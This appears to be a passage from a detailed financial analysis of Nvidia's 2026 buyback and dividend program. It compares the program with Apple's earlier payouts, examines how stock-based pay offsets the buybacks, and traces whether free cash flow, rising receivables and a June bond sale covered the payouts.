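Before the announcement, Wall Street analysts thought Nvidia could make its shares more popular by raising its small payouts, according to Axios. They hoped for a rise in the price-to-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by yearly earnings per share. A company that earns $10 a share and trades at $200 has a ratio of 20. If investors become willing to pay 25 times earnings, a change analysts call a re-rating, the price rises to $250 even though the company earns no more.

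Mark Lipacis of the investment bank Evercore ISI wrote that week that, judging by Apple's sharp payout increases in 2016 and 2017, a large program at Nvidia "could coincide with re-rating". Apple's valuation ratio had been shrinking for a long time before it recovered, and Lipacis expected Nvidia to pay out still more in 2027, according to Parameter (2026).

A higher price-to-earnings ratio would be worth far more to shareholders than the roughly 1.5% the buyback could add to earnings per share. If Nvidia's ratio rose by a quarter, its $5.4 trillion market value would grow by about $1.35 trillion, more than ten times the $118.5 billion available for buybacks.

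### Why analysts thought the shares were cheap

Analysts usually quote a forward ratio, based on the earnings they expect, but they don't all use the same period. Barchart's *Aggressive Share Buybacks and Dominant Positioning* (2026) put Nvidia at 26.7 times forward earnings in late May and its rival AMD at 81.3. But in a 20 May interview with Kress, Key Context's interviewer described Nvidia's forward ratio as lower than the S&P 500's. Barchart probably used the current financial year, while most other figures cover the next twelve months and so include more of Nvidia's growth.

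On the twelve-month measure, Nvidia's price-earnings ratio was probably in the low 20s in May. It was 18 in July, according to Bloomberg data cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia’s $1 trillion wipeout leaves AI titan trading at pre-boom prices* (2026). The share price on 20 May was slightly more than 20 times July's earnings estimates, and the ratio in May would have been higher because analysts' estimates were lower then. *Nvidia still ‘top pick’ after Q1 results beat* (Evans, 2026) put chip and hardware shares as a group at about 27 times earnings. Two weeks before the announcement, MarketWatch's *Here’s just how much Nvidia has been left behind* (2026) reported that Nvidia's discount to its industry was close to the widest in two years.

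That ratio was low for a company whose quarterly earnings per share had more than doubled in a year. Key Context's interviewer attributed it to fears that growth was near its peak. Investors were also moving money from Nvidia into memory-chip makers, and Nvidia's largest customers were designing their own chips. Compared with these factors, small payouts would be at most a minor cause.

Vivek Arya of Bank of America thought payouts affected Nvidia's valuation. Between 2022 and 2025 Nvidia returned 47% of its free cash flow to shareholders, against about 80% at comparable companies. It had also invested in AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and critics called this circular financing because the money could come back as orders for Nvidia's chips. Arya considered the criticism unfair but expected higher payouts to quiet it, attract new kinds of investors and narrow the stock's discount.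 In May Nvidia promised to return roughly half of its free cash flow, barely more than the 47% that Arya had found low.

### Apple's payouts from 2012

In March 2012, Apple announced a dividend of $2.65 a quarter, its first since 1995, for a yield of about 1.8%. It also planned to buy back $10 billion of shares over three years, mainly to offset those it gave employees. In April 2013 it raised the buyback program to $60 billion. By May 2017 the total had reached $210 billion, including an increase of $35 billion in each of the two years Lipacis cited. Apple raised its dividend by about 10% both times.

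In *Nvidia kündigt milliardenschweres Aktienrückkaufprogramm an*, Richard Clode, a fund manager at Janus Henderson, compared Nvidia's announcement with Apple's first one. He recalled that investors in 2012 doubted the iPhone's growth would last and wondered whether Apple would become the next Nokia. He said Apple showed its confidence through the payouts and eventually persuaded investors that its advantage was durable. Apple's shares then went from trading at a discount to the market to trading at a premium.

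The table shows what Apple paid out in each financial year, which ends in September. The share counts are adjusted for later splits. The ratio is the share price at the end of December divided by earnings per share for the financial year that ended that September.

| Financial year | Buybacks | Dividends | Shares outstanding | Price-to-earnings ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | none | $2.5 billion | 26.3 billion | 12.1 |
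| 2013 | $22.9 billion | $10.6 billion | 25.2 billion | 14.1 |
| 2014 | $45.0 billion | $11.1 billion | 23.5 billion | 17.1 |
| 2015 | $35.3 billion | $11.6 billion | 22.3 billion | 11.4 |
| 2016 | $29.7 billion | $12.2 billion | 21.3 billion | 13.9 |
| 2017 | $32.9 billion | $12.8 billion | 20.5 billion | 18.4 |
| 2018 | $72.7 billion | $13.7 billion | 19.0 billion | 13.2 |
| 2019 | $66.9 billion | $14.1 billion | 17.8 billion | 24.7 |

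Apple retired nearly a third of its shares in these seven years and its ratio doubled, but the timing fits the argument poorly. The ratio was about 17 when Apple announced its first payouts in March 2012 and had fallen below 10 by April 2013. In the two years Lipacis chose, it rose from 11.4 to 18.4. Apple announced larger programs in those years but paid out less cash, $88 billion compared with $103 billion in the two years before. Apple then nearly doubled its payouts in fiscal 2018, and the ratio ended that year lower.

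### How payouts might raise a valuation

A higher dividend can attract investors who want income, including funds that hold only shares above a minimum yield. Nvidia's dividend is too small to appeal to most of them. Even after the share price fell to $138.81 on 4 December, the yield was only 0.7%, while ten-year US government bonds paid 5.02%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Some funds look instead for a long record of dividend increases. S&P's index of US dividend growers, for example, requires ten consecutive years of increases, but Nvidia did not raise its dividend between 2020 and 2021.

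Payouts can also reduce investors' fear that managers will waste cash, the problem that Jensen described. If investors expect Nvidia to waste 20 cents of every dollar it keeps, paying out an extra $97 billion a year, about half of free cash flow at the first-quarter rate, would save shareholders $19 billion a year. At 20 times earnings, that saving would be worth about $390 billion, or 7% of Nvidia's market value in May. Larger payouts could plausibly raise the valuation this way, but investors would have to expect a lot of waste and trust Nvidia to keep paying for many years.

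Finally, a company that regularly buys its own shares adds to demand for them. The holders who value the shares least tend to sell first, so the price may have to rise to draw out more sellers. The effect is likely to be small at Nvidia because its purchases in the whole first quarter amounted to less than one average day's trading. Apple retired about 4% of its shares a year in fiscal 2016 and 2017, whereas $80 billion would have bought 1.5% of Nvidia.

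### Modigliani and Miller's argument

In *Dividend Policy, Growth, and the Valuation of Shares* (1961), the economists Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani gave the classic reason to doubt that payouts raise a company's value. They proved that the size of a company's dividend does not affect its value if there are no taxes or trading costs, everyone has the same information, and the company has already decided what to invest.

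Let X be the company's cash from operations over the coming year, I its investment and D its dividend. V₁ is the value of the whole company at the end of the year, and k is the return investors require. If the company pays out more than X − I, it must sell new shares worth D − (X − I) to cover the difference. The new shareholders then own that much of V₁, which leaves the existing shareholders with V₁ − D + X − I. They also receive the dividend, so their shares are worth this much today:

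V = [D + (V₁ − D + X − I)] / (1 + k) = (X − I + V₁) / (1 + k)

The dividend (D) cancels out because a higher one leaves existing shareholders with a correspondingly smaller stake in the company's future. Shareholders can also create their own dividend by selling a few shares, or undo one by buying more, so they have no reason to pay extra for a company that pays one.

The same logic applies to a buyback. A company worth $1,000, including $100 in cash, has ten shares at $100 each. If it uses the cash to buy back one share, it is worth $900 and has nine shares, still worth $100 each.

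A payout can still change the price-to-earnings ratio a little, because it removes both cash and the interest on that cash. For Nvidia, the two effects nearly cancel. At the May price, the company was worth 29.9 times its annualized first-quarter earnings, with or without the $80 billion.

Miller and Modigliani also considered investors who prefer high or low dividends. They expected each company to attract shareholders who liked its dividend policy, and thought the share price would not depend on which group held the stock. New income-seeking shareholders would therefore raise Nvidia's valuation only if too few other companies paid the dividends they wanted, which is unlikely because most large American companies pay dividends.

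Real markets have taxes, and managers know things that investors don't, so the theorem does not rule out a higher valuation. But anyone who predicts one has to say which imperfection would cause it. Taxes mostly count against payouts. More promising candidates are investors' fear that managers will waste retained cash and what investors learn from payouts about managers' expectations.

### Other causes of Apple's re-rating

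Apple's price-to-earnings ratio rose when its earnings were about to grow. Revenue fell 8% in fiscal 2016, its first yearly decline since 2001, and then recovered. Earnings per share rose from $8.31 in fiscal 2016 to $9.21 in 2017 and $11.91 in 2018. Investors at the end of 2017 were already paying for some of that growth. Dividing the year-end price by the following fiscal year's reported earnings gives a ratio that rises only from 12.7 in 2015 to 14.2 in 2017. Most of the re-rating that Lipacis pointed to disappears on this measure.

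Part of the increase in earnings came from tax reform. In December 2017 Congress cut the federal tax rate on corporate profits from 35% to 21% and made it cheaper for American companies to bring home cash held abroad. Apple had about $250 billion overseas, which helps explain the jump in its buybacks in fiscal 2018. Investors had expected a tax cut for much of 2017. Nvidia has no comparable amount of cash held abroad, and it now pays a buyback tax that did not exist then.

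Apple's business also became less dependent on selling the next iPhone. Revenue from services, such as app store fees and subscriptions, grew from $19.9 billion in fiscal 2015 to $46.3 billion in 2019, or from 9% to 18% of total revenue. By 2019 services had a gross margin of 64%, twice that of Apple's products. Investors could reasonably pay more for each dollar of profit from a business like that, whatever Apple did with its cash.

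Lower interest rates help explain mainly the later part of the rise in Apple's price-to-earnings ratio. Lower rates make distant profits worth more today, which generally raises such ratios. Ten-year US government bonds yielded about 2.3% at the end of 2015 and 2.4% at the end of 2017, so rates can't explain the rise between those dates. The yield then fell below 1% in 2020, when Apple's ratio reached about 40. With yields at 5% in December 2026, low rates are not raising Nvidia's ratio.

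Nvidia's sales have also been less stable than Apple's. In Apple's worst quarter between 2012 and 2019, revenue was 15% lower than a year earlier. Nvidia's was down 31% in early 2019 and 21% in the quarter to January 2023. Apple had a billion devices in use by 2016, and their owners replaced them every few years, while Nvidia depends on a data-center construction boom that could last for any length of time. Investors who feared that Apple's profits would collapse saw them hold up for several years, and Nvidia's shareholders may need similar evidence before they pay a higher price relative to earnings.

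### Nvidia's ratio since May

The shares wobbled after the announcement and traded near $224 the next day, almost unchanged.

By July, Nvidia's shares were 16% below their record of 14 May, although analysts had raised their profit estimates by 13% in three months. In September the board authorized the further $150 billion of buybacks, and the share price reached a new record in October. The forward price-to-earnings ratio was still only about 17, compared with 19 for the S&P 500, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Heads For $6 Trillion Value With Chipmaker Back At Record* (2026). The share price had risen with expected earnings, but investors had not put a higher multiple on those earnings.

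By early December, the forward ratio had fallen to roughly half its May level, whichever provider's figure is used. On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, it was 11.7, according to FactSet data in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Stock At 15-Year-Low P/E*. By 4 December it was about 9.6, according to a chart reproduced in the German article *Nvidia Aktie nur noch mit dem 9,6-Fachen des Gewinns bewertet* (2026). The article also gave a ratio of just under 15 on the past year's earnings. Other providers' forward figures ranged from 8.3 to nearly 10.

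The payouts probably did not cause that fall. CNA's *Nvidia PE falls to 14-year low* attributed the November decline to the scandal around Huang and to worries about a slowdown in data center construction. The investment firm Bernstein cut its price target from $400 to $200 without changing its earnings estimates, because it was no longer willing to put as high a multiple on them. According to Mint's *From Jensen Huang to Steve Jobs* (2026), the shares rose 31.5% after the board reinstated Huang. This re-rating came without any change in the payouts.

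According to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026), the shares fell 7.8% on 4 December amid reports of weak revenue growth at OpenAI and of Nvidia's late filing, and Nvidia confirmed both the late filing and the material weakness. The S&P 500's ratio had slipped only from above 20 in July to about 18 in mid-November, so a market-wide decline explains little of the fall in Nvidia's ratio.

Nvidia's ratio might have fallen further with smaller payouts, and six months is a short time to judge by. Apple's ratio also fell in the year after its first announcement. Lipacis claimed only that a re-rating could coincide with larger payouts, so Nvidia's experience does not refute that claim, but so far it does not support it either.

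The ratio may also be low because the earnings estimates are too high, rather than because the share price is too low. Andy Constant of the research firm Damped Spring Advisors argues that the bubble is in the profit forecasts. If Nvidia earned half of what analysts expect, buyers at $138.81 would have paid about 19 times earnings, close to what investors were paying for the S&P 500.

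## The view that buybacks offset employee stock pay or overpay for shares

Some critics think Nvidia's buybacks waste shareholders' money, regardless of how investors value the shares. They argue that much of the spending only offsets the shares Nvidia issues to employees, and that companies tend to buy back the most stock when profits and share prices are near a peak. Either complaint could be true without the other, since a company can buy at excellent prices and still end up with as many shares as it started with.

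### Burry's criticism and Nvidia's reply

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that Nvidia's buybacks were offsetting employee stock pay. He wrote on X that Nvidia had spent $112.5 billion on its own stock since the start of 2018, yet had 47 million more shares than before. Over the same period, Nvidia had recorded $20.5 billion of stock-based compensation, the pay it gives employees in shares. Burry put the true cost of that pay at the full $112.5 billion, as reported by Shanthi M (2025) in *Michael Burry Tears Into Nvidia After Q3, Flags Gaping Accounting Holes*. He calculated that this halved shareholders' true earnings.

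Nvidia replied with a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts, according to Fortune (2025). The company put its repurchases at $91 billion and suggested that Burry had wrongly included taxes on restricted stock units. It also objected to mixing employee grants with the performance of the buyback program, The American Bazaar reported. Burry stood by his analysis, according to Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025).

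A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share after they stay at the company for a set time. The employee owes income tax on the share the day they receive it, which is when it "vests". Nvidia withholds some of the vesting shares and pays the tax in cash, so an employee with 100 vesting shares might receive about 63.

Those taxes explain the gap between the two totals. Nvidia's cash flow statements from fiscal 2019 to October 2025 show about $91 billion of repurchases and about $21 billion of taxes on employees' shares, or $112 billion together. Nvidia was right that the taxes are not repurchases, but Burry had good reason to count them because that cash also keeps the share count down. Shareholders end up in the same position whether Nvidia withholds a share and pays $200 of tax or issues the share and buys it back for $200.

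### What the stock pay really cost

Burry was also right that the buybacks of those eight years did little more than offset new shares. But that does not mean the employees' pay cost $112.5 billion. Suppose Nvidia gave an engineer a share worth $5 and bought one back years later for $150. If it had instead sold that share to an investor for $5, paid the engineer the $5 in cash, and later made the same buyback, shareholders would have been no better off, and the engineer's pay would have been $5.

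The $20.5 billion in the accounts understates what employees received. Accountants value the shares at their price on the day of the grant and spread that cost over the years until the shares vest. In the first half of fiscal 2027, 63 million employee shares vested, with an average value at grant of $54.60, or $3.4 billion in total, according to Nvidia's quarterly filing (2026). Nvidia withheld 23 million shares for tax at an average of about $197. At that price, the 63 million shares were worth roughly $12.4 billion when they vested.

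If Nvidia withheld the same proportion of shares throughout, $21 billion of taxes implies that employees received shares worth about $58 billion at vesting. That is nearly three times the expense Nvidia recorded and about half of Burry's figure. Using it in place of the recorded expense would have reduced Nvidia's profits over the period, which Burry put at $205 billion, by a little under a fifth. The estimate is rough and leaves out gains on stock options.

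Nvidia argued in its memo that employees' gains from a rising share price did not make the original grants excessive. That is a fair defense of the directors who approved the grants, but shareholders still have to pay the current price for the shares bought back to offset them.

The gap between grant value and market value has narrowed. At the end of July, employees held 168 million unvested shares with an average grant value of $120.41. At the 4 December closing price of $138.81, those shares were worth only 15% more than their grant value. The 49 million shares Nvidia granted in the first half, at an average of $183.74, were worth less than when they were granted. Nvidia may have to grant more shares to keep the employees who received them.

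### Stock pay and buybacks in the second quarter

A single recent quarter gives a clearer picture of the current program than Burry's eight-year total.

| Second quarter of fiscal 2027 | Shares | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Repurchased | 94.4 million | $19.7 billion |
| Issued, before tax withholding | 32 million | none |
| Withheld for employees' taxes | 12 million | $2.4 billion |
| Net fall in share count | 74 million | |

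After withholding, Nvidia issued 20 million new shares. Offsetting them took about a fifth of the repurchased shares, or $4.1 billion at the average price of about $207. Including the taxes, Nvidia spent about $6.5 billion to prevent dilution, more than three times the $2.0 billion it recorded as stock-based compensation expense. The remaining $15.5 billion or so reduced the share count. Burry's objection therefore applies to about 30% of the cash Nvidia spent on its shares that quarter.

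Over the year to July 2026, Nvidia bought back 292 million shares for about $56 billion, and the number outstanding fell by 200 million. Shares issued to employees offset almost a third of the purchases.

Nvidia's average diluted share count, which includes an allowance for shares employees have yet to receive, fell 1.0%, from 24,532 million in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 to 24,285 million a year later. It had already fallen 1.2% in the year to October 2025, according to the filing Nvidia published when Burry was writing. If the buybacks had only offset employee stock pay, the count would have stayed roughly level.

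Nvidia has since changed how it reports adjusted profit, the measure most analysts quote. Many technology companies leave stock-based compensation out of adjusted profit because granting it uses no cash. Nvidia began counting it as an expense in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and restated earlier periods. The restatement lowered adjusted earnings for the second quarter of fiscal 2026 from $1.05 a share to $1.01. Adjusted earnings for the second quarter of fiscal 2027 were $2.22 a share, and would have been about 7 cents higher under the old method.

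The change addresses the objection that Nvidia treated stock pay as free in its preferred profit figure. It does not address Burry's complaint that the recorded expense is too low, because Nvidia still values the shares at their price when granted. Free cash flow also leaves out the taxes on employees' shares, because accountants class them as financing. Deducting those taxes would have cut second-quarter free cash flow by about 11%.

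### Intel's purchases before its decline

Companies have the most cash to spend on buybacks when profits are high, and their share prices are usually high then too. Companies in the S&P 500 spent $589 billion on buybacks in 2007, just before the financial crisis, and $138 billion in 2009, when shares were much cheaper.

Critics of chip companies' buybacks often cite Intel. *Why the CHIPS Are Down* (Lazonick and Hopkins, 2021) criticized the industry for seeking government subsidies after spending heavily on its own shares. Intel spent $38.5 billion on buybacks from 2018 to 2020, at about $50 a share. It was earning record revenue but had fallen behind TSMC in manufacturing, and it later needed far more money for new factories. Intel cut its dividend by about two-thirds in 2023, suspended it in 2024 and lost $18.8 billion that year.

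In 2025 Intel issued new shares to the US government at $20.47 each, and Nvidia, a competitor, agreed to buy $5 billion of new Intel shares at $23.28 each. Intel had in effect bought back shares at higher prices than it later sold them for.

Intel's shares did not look expensive at $50, or about 11 times yearly earnings. Nvidia traded at a slightly lower forward ratio of 9.6 on 4 December 2026. The low ratio did not protect Intel's shareholders, because the earnings disappeared. The comparison is weaker on investment, since Intel bought back shares instead of building factories it needed, while Nvidia pays other companies to make its chips.

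### Nvidia's purchases since 2022

Nvidia's buybacks in fiscal 2023, which covered most of calendar 2022, are a strong counterexample. Demand for gaming chips collapsed that year, Nvidia's profit fell by more than half, and its share price dropped by about two-thirds from its 2021 peak. The company still spent $10.0 billion on buybacks, at an average price equivalent to about $16 in today's shares. Even after the fall in late 2026, the shares were worth more than eight times that.

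| Financial year | Spent on buybacks | Shares bought, adjusted for splits | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $10.0 billion | 630 million | $16 |
| 2024 | $9.7 billion | 210 million | $46 |
| 2025 | $34.0 billion | 310 million | $110 |
| 2026 | $40.4 billion | 282 million | $143 |
| 2027, first half | $39.8 billion | 203 million | $196 |

The later purchases fit the critics' pattern much better. Nvidia bought 39% of the shares in the table with 7% of the money in fiscal 2023, but only 12% of the shares with 30% of the money in the first half of fiscal 2027. It also missed an earlier opportunity by buying nothing in fiscal 2020, 2021 or 2022, when its share price rose more than fivefold. During that period it was paying for the networking company Mellanox and trying to acquire the chip designer Arm.

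In the second quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia bought more shares as the price fell. It bought 28.7 million at $214.32 in the first four weeks and 58.5 million at $202.40 in the last five. The saving of $11.92 a share was small compared with the later drop in the share price. Nvidia spent about another $22 billion on buybacks in the third quarter, but details of the prices it paid are not yet available because its quarterly filing is late.

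If a company pays too much, the shareholders who stay lose money to those who sell. With *N* shares outstanding before the buyback, *n* shares bought, *P* the price paid and *V* the true value of a share, each remaining share loses:

L = n(P − V) / (N − n)

If Nvidia's shares were worth $138.81, the first-half purchases would have cost remaining shareholders about $11.7 billion, or 48 cents a share. But one day's price is a poor guide to true value. The shares had closed at $152.55 four days earlier, according to finanzen.at's *Down 16% in 2026, Is Nvidia Stock a Buy on the Dip?* (2026), and much of the autumn's fall came with Huang's resignation rather than lower earnings estimates.

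Nvidia could lose much more on its future purchases. If it spent its remaining $227 billion on shares at twice their true value, it would overpay by about $114 billion, or roughly $5 for each share left outstanding.

### Research on the timing of buybacks

The best-known evidence that companies time buybacks well comes from *Market Underreaction to Open Market Share Repurchases* (1995), by David Ikenberry, Josef Lakonishok and Theo Vermaelen. They studied 1,239 buyback announcements by American companies between 1980 and 1990. Over the following four years, the companies' shares returned on average 12.1% more than those of similar companies. For companies whose share prices were low relative to their book value (assets minus liabilities), the difference was 45.3%. The researchers concluded that managers often buy when shares are cheap and that investors are slow to react.

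They found no such gain for companies with high share prices relative to book value. Nvidia belongs in that group, because its market value in December was still about 15 times the shareholders' equity it reported in July.

Later researchers questioned the finding. Mark Mitchell and Erik Stafford (2000) pointed out that returns after different announcements overlap in time and tend to move together, so a large sample contains less independent evidence than it appears to. After they corrected for this, the abnormal returns were no longer statistically significant. Fangjian Fu and Sheng Huang (2016) found that the gains had disappeared for buybacks announced from 2003 to 2012. Alberto Manconi, Urs Peyer and Vermaelen (2019) defended the original result with evidence of gains in many countries.

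All these studies measure returns after an announcement, but Nvidia can wait months before it buys. Studies of actual purchases are more relevant, though their results also conflict. Amy Dittmar and Laura Field (2015) found that companies, especially those that bought rarely, paid less than the average market price around the time they bought. Alice Bonaimé, Kristine Hankins and Bradford Jordan (2016) found that companies did worse by about two percentage points a year than if they had spent the same amount evenly over time.

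Both findings can be true, because managers may pick good weeks within a bad year. Nvidia's record is consistent with this. If it had spread the $134 billion in the table evenly over four and a half years, it would have retired about 3.1 billion shares instead of 1.6 billion. But poor timing of this kind can come from a lack of cash as much as from bad judgment. Nvidia could not have afforded to spread its purchases evenly, because that would have taken about $30 billion in fiscal 2023, when its free cash flow was under $4 billion.

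### The earnings that would justify the 2026 purchases

Whether Nvidia overpaid in 2026 depends mainly on what it earns over the next several years. The table shows the annual return over five years on a share repurchased at $196, the average price in the first half of fiscal 2027. The return includes the $1 a year in dividends that Nvidia no longer pays on that share, and it assumes the stock will trade at either 15 or 20 times earnings at the end of the five years.

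| Yearly earnings per share in five years | Return at 15 times earnings | Return at 20 times earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | −16% | −12% |
| $10 | −5% | 1% |
| $15 | 3% | 9% |
| $20 | 9% | 16% |
| $25 | 14% | 21% |

Nvidia reported adjusted earnings of $2.68 a share for the third quarter, an annual rate of $10.72. If the stock trades at 15 times earnings, annual earnings would have to nearly double to about $21 a share and stay there for the first-half purchases to earn shareholders 10% a year. At 20 times earnings, $15.50 would be enough. Analysts' forecasts in early December implied about $14.50 over the next twelve months, so Nvidia could come close within a couple of years. But if AI spending then fell and earnings returned to $10, the purchases would have been a poor use of money even though the forecasts had been right at first.

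A lower share price makes the remaining buybacks easier to justify. If earnings reach $15 a share and the price-to-earnings ratio is 15, a share bought at $138.81 would return about 11% a year, while one bought at $196 would return 3%. The remaining $227 billion would retire 6.8% of the company's shares at the December price, compared with 4.6% at the second quarter's average price.

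## Whether Nvidia's cash flow has covered the payouts

Over the first nine months of fiscal 2027, Nvidia generated $113.7 billion of free cash flow and paid out $73.4 billion, or 65% of it, in buybacks and dividends. But in the second quarter, the first with the new dividend, payouts exceeded free cash flow by $4.4 billion.

| Quarter of fiscal 2027 | Free cash flow | Buybacks | Dividends | Total payouts | Payouts as a share of free cash flow |
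|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $48.6 billion | $19.3 billion | $0.2 billion | $19.6 billion | 40% |
| Second | $21.3 billion | $19.7 billion | $6.0 billion | $25.8 billion | 121% |
| Third | $43.8 billion | about $22 billion | about $6 billion | $28.1 billion | 64% |
| Nine months | $113.7 billion | about $61 billion | about $12 billion | $73.4 billion | 65% |

The figures for the first two quarters come from the cash flow statement that Nvidia published in August. Nvidia's announcements gave slightly higher payouts for those quarters, about $20.0 billion and $26.0 billion, but the nine-month figure is still 65%. The third-quarter free cash flow comes from *NVIDIA* (2026), a summary of the results on the German site AktienCheck. The split between buybacks and dividends in that quarter is an estimate based on about 24.1 billion shares.

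Buybacks barely changed between the first two quarters, even though free cash flow fell by more than half. The new dividend accounted for almost all of the increase in payouts. At the old rate of one cent a share, second-quarter payouts would have been about $20.0 billion, which free cash flow would have covered.

On the August results call, Kress said Nvidia had returned 60% of its free cash flow so far that year, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The cash flow statement gives 65% for those six months. Kress also said Nvidia intended to return excess free cash flow "net of strategic uses". The pledge Nvidia made in November therefore dates back at least to August, before Huang's resignation.

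### Why profit and cash flow diverged

Net income rose slightly between the first and second quarters, but free cash flow fell by $27 billion. The table shows the adjustments from net income to free cash flow.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | $58.3 billion | $59.7 billion |
| Gains on stakes in other companies | −$15.9 billion | −$7.8 billion |
| Other items that did not involve cash | +$4.4 billion | +$2.9 billion |
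| Increase in receivables | −$2.2 billion | −$22.3 billion |
| Increase in inventories | −$4.4 billion | −$5.8 billion |
| Increase in prepaid expenses and other assets | −$1.0 billion | −$5.5 billion |
| Increase in unpaid bills, taxes and other liabilities | +$11.2 billion | +$2.9 billion |
| Cash from operations | $50.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Spending on property, equipment and intangible assets | −$1.8 billion | −$2.7 billion |
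| Free cash flow | $48.6 billion | $21.3 billion |

Nvidia records increases in the value of its shares in other companies as profit. It receives no cash unless it sells the shares, and the proceeds then count as investing cash flow, which is not part of free cash flow. These gains made up 23% of Nvidia's pre-tax profit in the first quarter, 11% in the second and 2% in the third. They explain why net income was so far above free cash flow in the first quarter, but not why free cash flow fell in the second, when the gains were smaller.

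Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributed the fall in operating cash flow to working capital, mainly receivables and inventories, and to higher tax payments. American companies pay federal tax on the current year's profit in four installments. For a financial year like Nvidia's, these are due in mid-May, mid-July, mid-October and mid-January, so none falls in the first quarter and two fall in the second.

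The same thing happened a year earlier, when free cash flow fell from $26.1 billion in the first quarter to $13.5 billion in the second, so a forecast based on the first quarter alone will usually be too high. Multiplying the more recent first quarter by four gives $194 billion a year, whereas the nine-month rate is about $152 billion a year. Half of the lower figure is $76 billion, about $21 billion less than a promise to pay out half seemed to imply in May.

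Tax timing matters less over nine months, but Nvidia still turned less of its profit into cash than a year earlier. Excluding gains on stakes and a few smaller items, each dollar of profit in the first three quarters came with 69 cents of free cash flow, down from 82 cents in the same period of fiscal 2026. Most of the missing cash was in receivables, the money customers owe for goods already delivered.

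### Customers are taking longer to pay

Analysts measure how quickly customers pay by calculating days of sales outstanding:

Days of sales outstanding = (receivables / quarterly revenue) × days in the quarter

At the end of April, customers owed Nvidia about $40.7 billion on quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, or 45 days of sales. By the end of July they owed $63.1 billion on revenue of $96.2 billion, or 60 days. Kress had forecast in May that the figure would be in the mid-50s of days, so Nvidia expected payment to slow, but by less than it did.

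If customers had still been paying after 45 days, higher revenue would have added about $7 billion to receivables. Slower payment added the other $15 billion. If customers had paid after 55 days, in line with Kress's forecast, receivables would have been about $58.2 billion and free cash flow about $26.2 billion, just enough to cover the quarter's payouts. They took about five days longer than that, which accounts for roughly the whole shortfall.

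Nvidia said it had given certain customers with investment-grade credit ratings more time to pay as part of large agreements covering several quarters. Longer payment terms work like a short loan from Nvidia to the customer. Customers with good ratings seldom default, so the money should still arrive, but Nvidia has to pay its suppliers, taxes and shareholders in the meantime.

A company with scarce products should not normally have to offer easier payment terms. The published figures fit two possible explanations. Nvidia may have accepted later payment in return for large orders placed well in advance, which would help it plan production. Less reassuringly, even strong customers may be struggling to pay for so many data centers at once.

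Receivables kept growing in the third quarter, reaching $81 billion, more than double the January figure, according to Protos' *Nvidia touts 'record' quarter despite major red flags*. That is about 64 days of sales. Receivables rose by roughly $18 billion during the quarter, more than the $15 billion gap between cash from operations and net income excluding gains on stakes.

The third-quarter figures are also less certain than the earlier ones because they come from a press release, and company officers certify only the quarterly report, which is late. Protos noted that Nvidia had filed within a day of its results in each of the previous nine quarters, and that The Wall Street Journal had reported a Securities and Exchange Commission investigation of the company's disclosures. An error in the accounts could affect revenue, receivables or the classification of cash flows, but would be less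 likely to affect the amount Nvidia paid to shareholders, which banks and brokers also record.

### Where the second quarter's cash came from

Nvidia had large expenses in the second quarter besides the payouts. The table leaves out transfers between its bank accounts and the debt securities it holds as savings, because these transfers do not change how much money it has available.

| Cash in | | Cash out | |
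|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | $24.1 billion | Buybacks | $19.7 billion |
| Bond sale, after costs | $24.9 billion | Purchases of stakes in other companies | $15.8 billion |
| Sales of such stakes | $7.2 billion | Dividends | $6.0 billion |
| Other | $0.1 billion | Payment to the chip designer Groq | $2.9 billion |
| | | Property, equipment and intangible assets | $2.7 billion |
| | | Taxes on employees' shares | $2.4 billion |
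| | | Acquisitions | $0.2 billion |
| Total | $56.3 billion | Total | $49.9 billion |

Nvidia saved the difference of $6.4 billion. Its cash and debt securities rose from $50.3 billion at the end of April to $56.6 billion at the end of July.

Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds in June 2026, which brought in slightly more than its operations did. The bonds have seven maturities, so Nvidia will repay the debt in stages. Investors placed about $85 billion of orders, more than three times the amount on offer. The bonds are unsecured, meaning no particular assets back them, and the demand suggests lenders had little doubt that Nvidia could repay.

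Nvidia said it would use the borrowed money for "general corporate purposes", a standard phrase in bond sales that allows a company to spend the money on almost anything, including buybacks. The sale raised Nvidia's total debt from about $8.5 billion to $33.4 billion. At an assumed interest rate of 5.5%, the new bonds would cost about $1.4 billion a year, which is small compared with Nvidia's operating profit of $63.7 billion in that quarter alone.

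### Did Nvidia borrow to buy back shares?

Nvidia may have used debt to help fund the payouts, because in the quarter when it borrowed $25 billion, it paid shareholders more than its free cash flow. The timing of its share purchases doesn't show that it was waiting for the bond money. It bought only about 7 million shares in the four weeks to 21 June, then 58.5 million in the next five weeks. But in the first quarter, when it sold no bonds, it also made most of its purchases in the last five weeks.

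Nvidia could have covered the $4.4 billion shortfall without borrowing $25 billion through bonds. It began the quarter with more than eleven times the shortfall in cash and debt securities, and ended with even more. The bonds may still have helped fund the payouts, because a company can pay for buybacks from its bank account and then refill the account with borrowed money.

A better test is how Nvidia's savings would have changed if it had not sold the bonds. With all its other spending unchanged, they would have fallen by $18.5 billion, to about $32 billion. Still without the bonds, they would have risen by $7.3 billion if Nvidia had made no payouts, and fallen by only $2.7 billion if it had kept the payouts but bought no stakes in other companies. Without borrowing, Nvidia could have paid for either the payouts or the stakes with little strain, but paying for both would have used more than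 a third of its savings.

The result is similar for the first half of the year as a whole, without the distortion from the tax dates. Nvidia had $24.6 billion of free cash flow left after paying shareholders. Excluding debt, its other spending exceeded its other receipts by $42.4 billion, mostly because it bought stakes in other companies. The bonds covered the $17.8 billion gap and added about $7 billion to savings.

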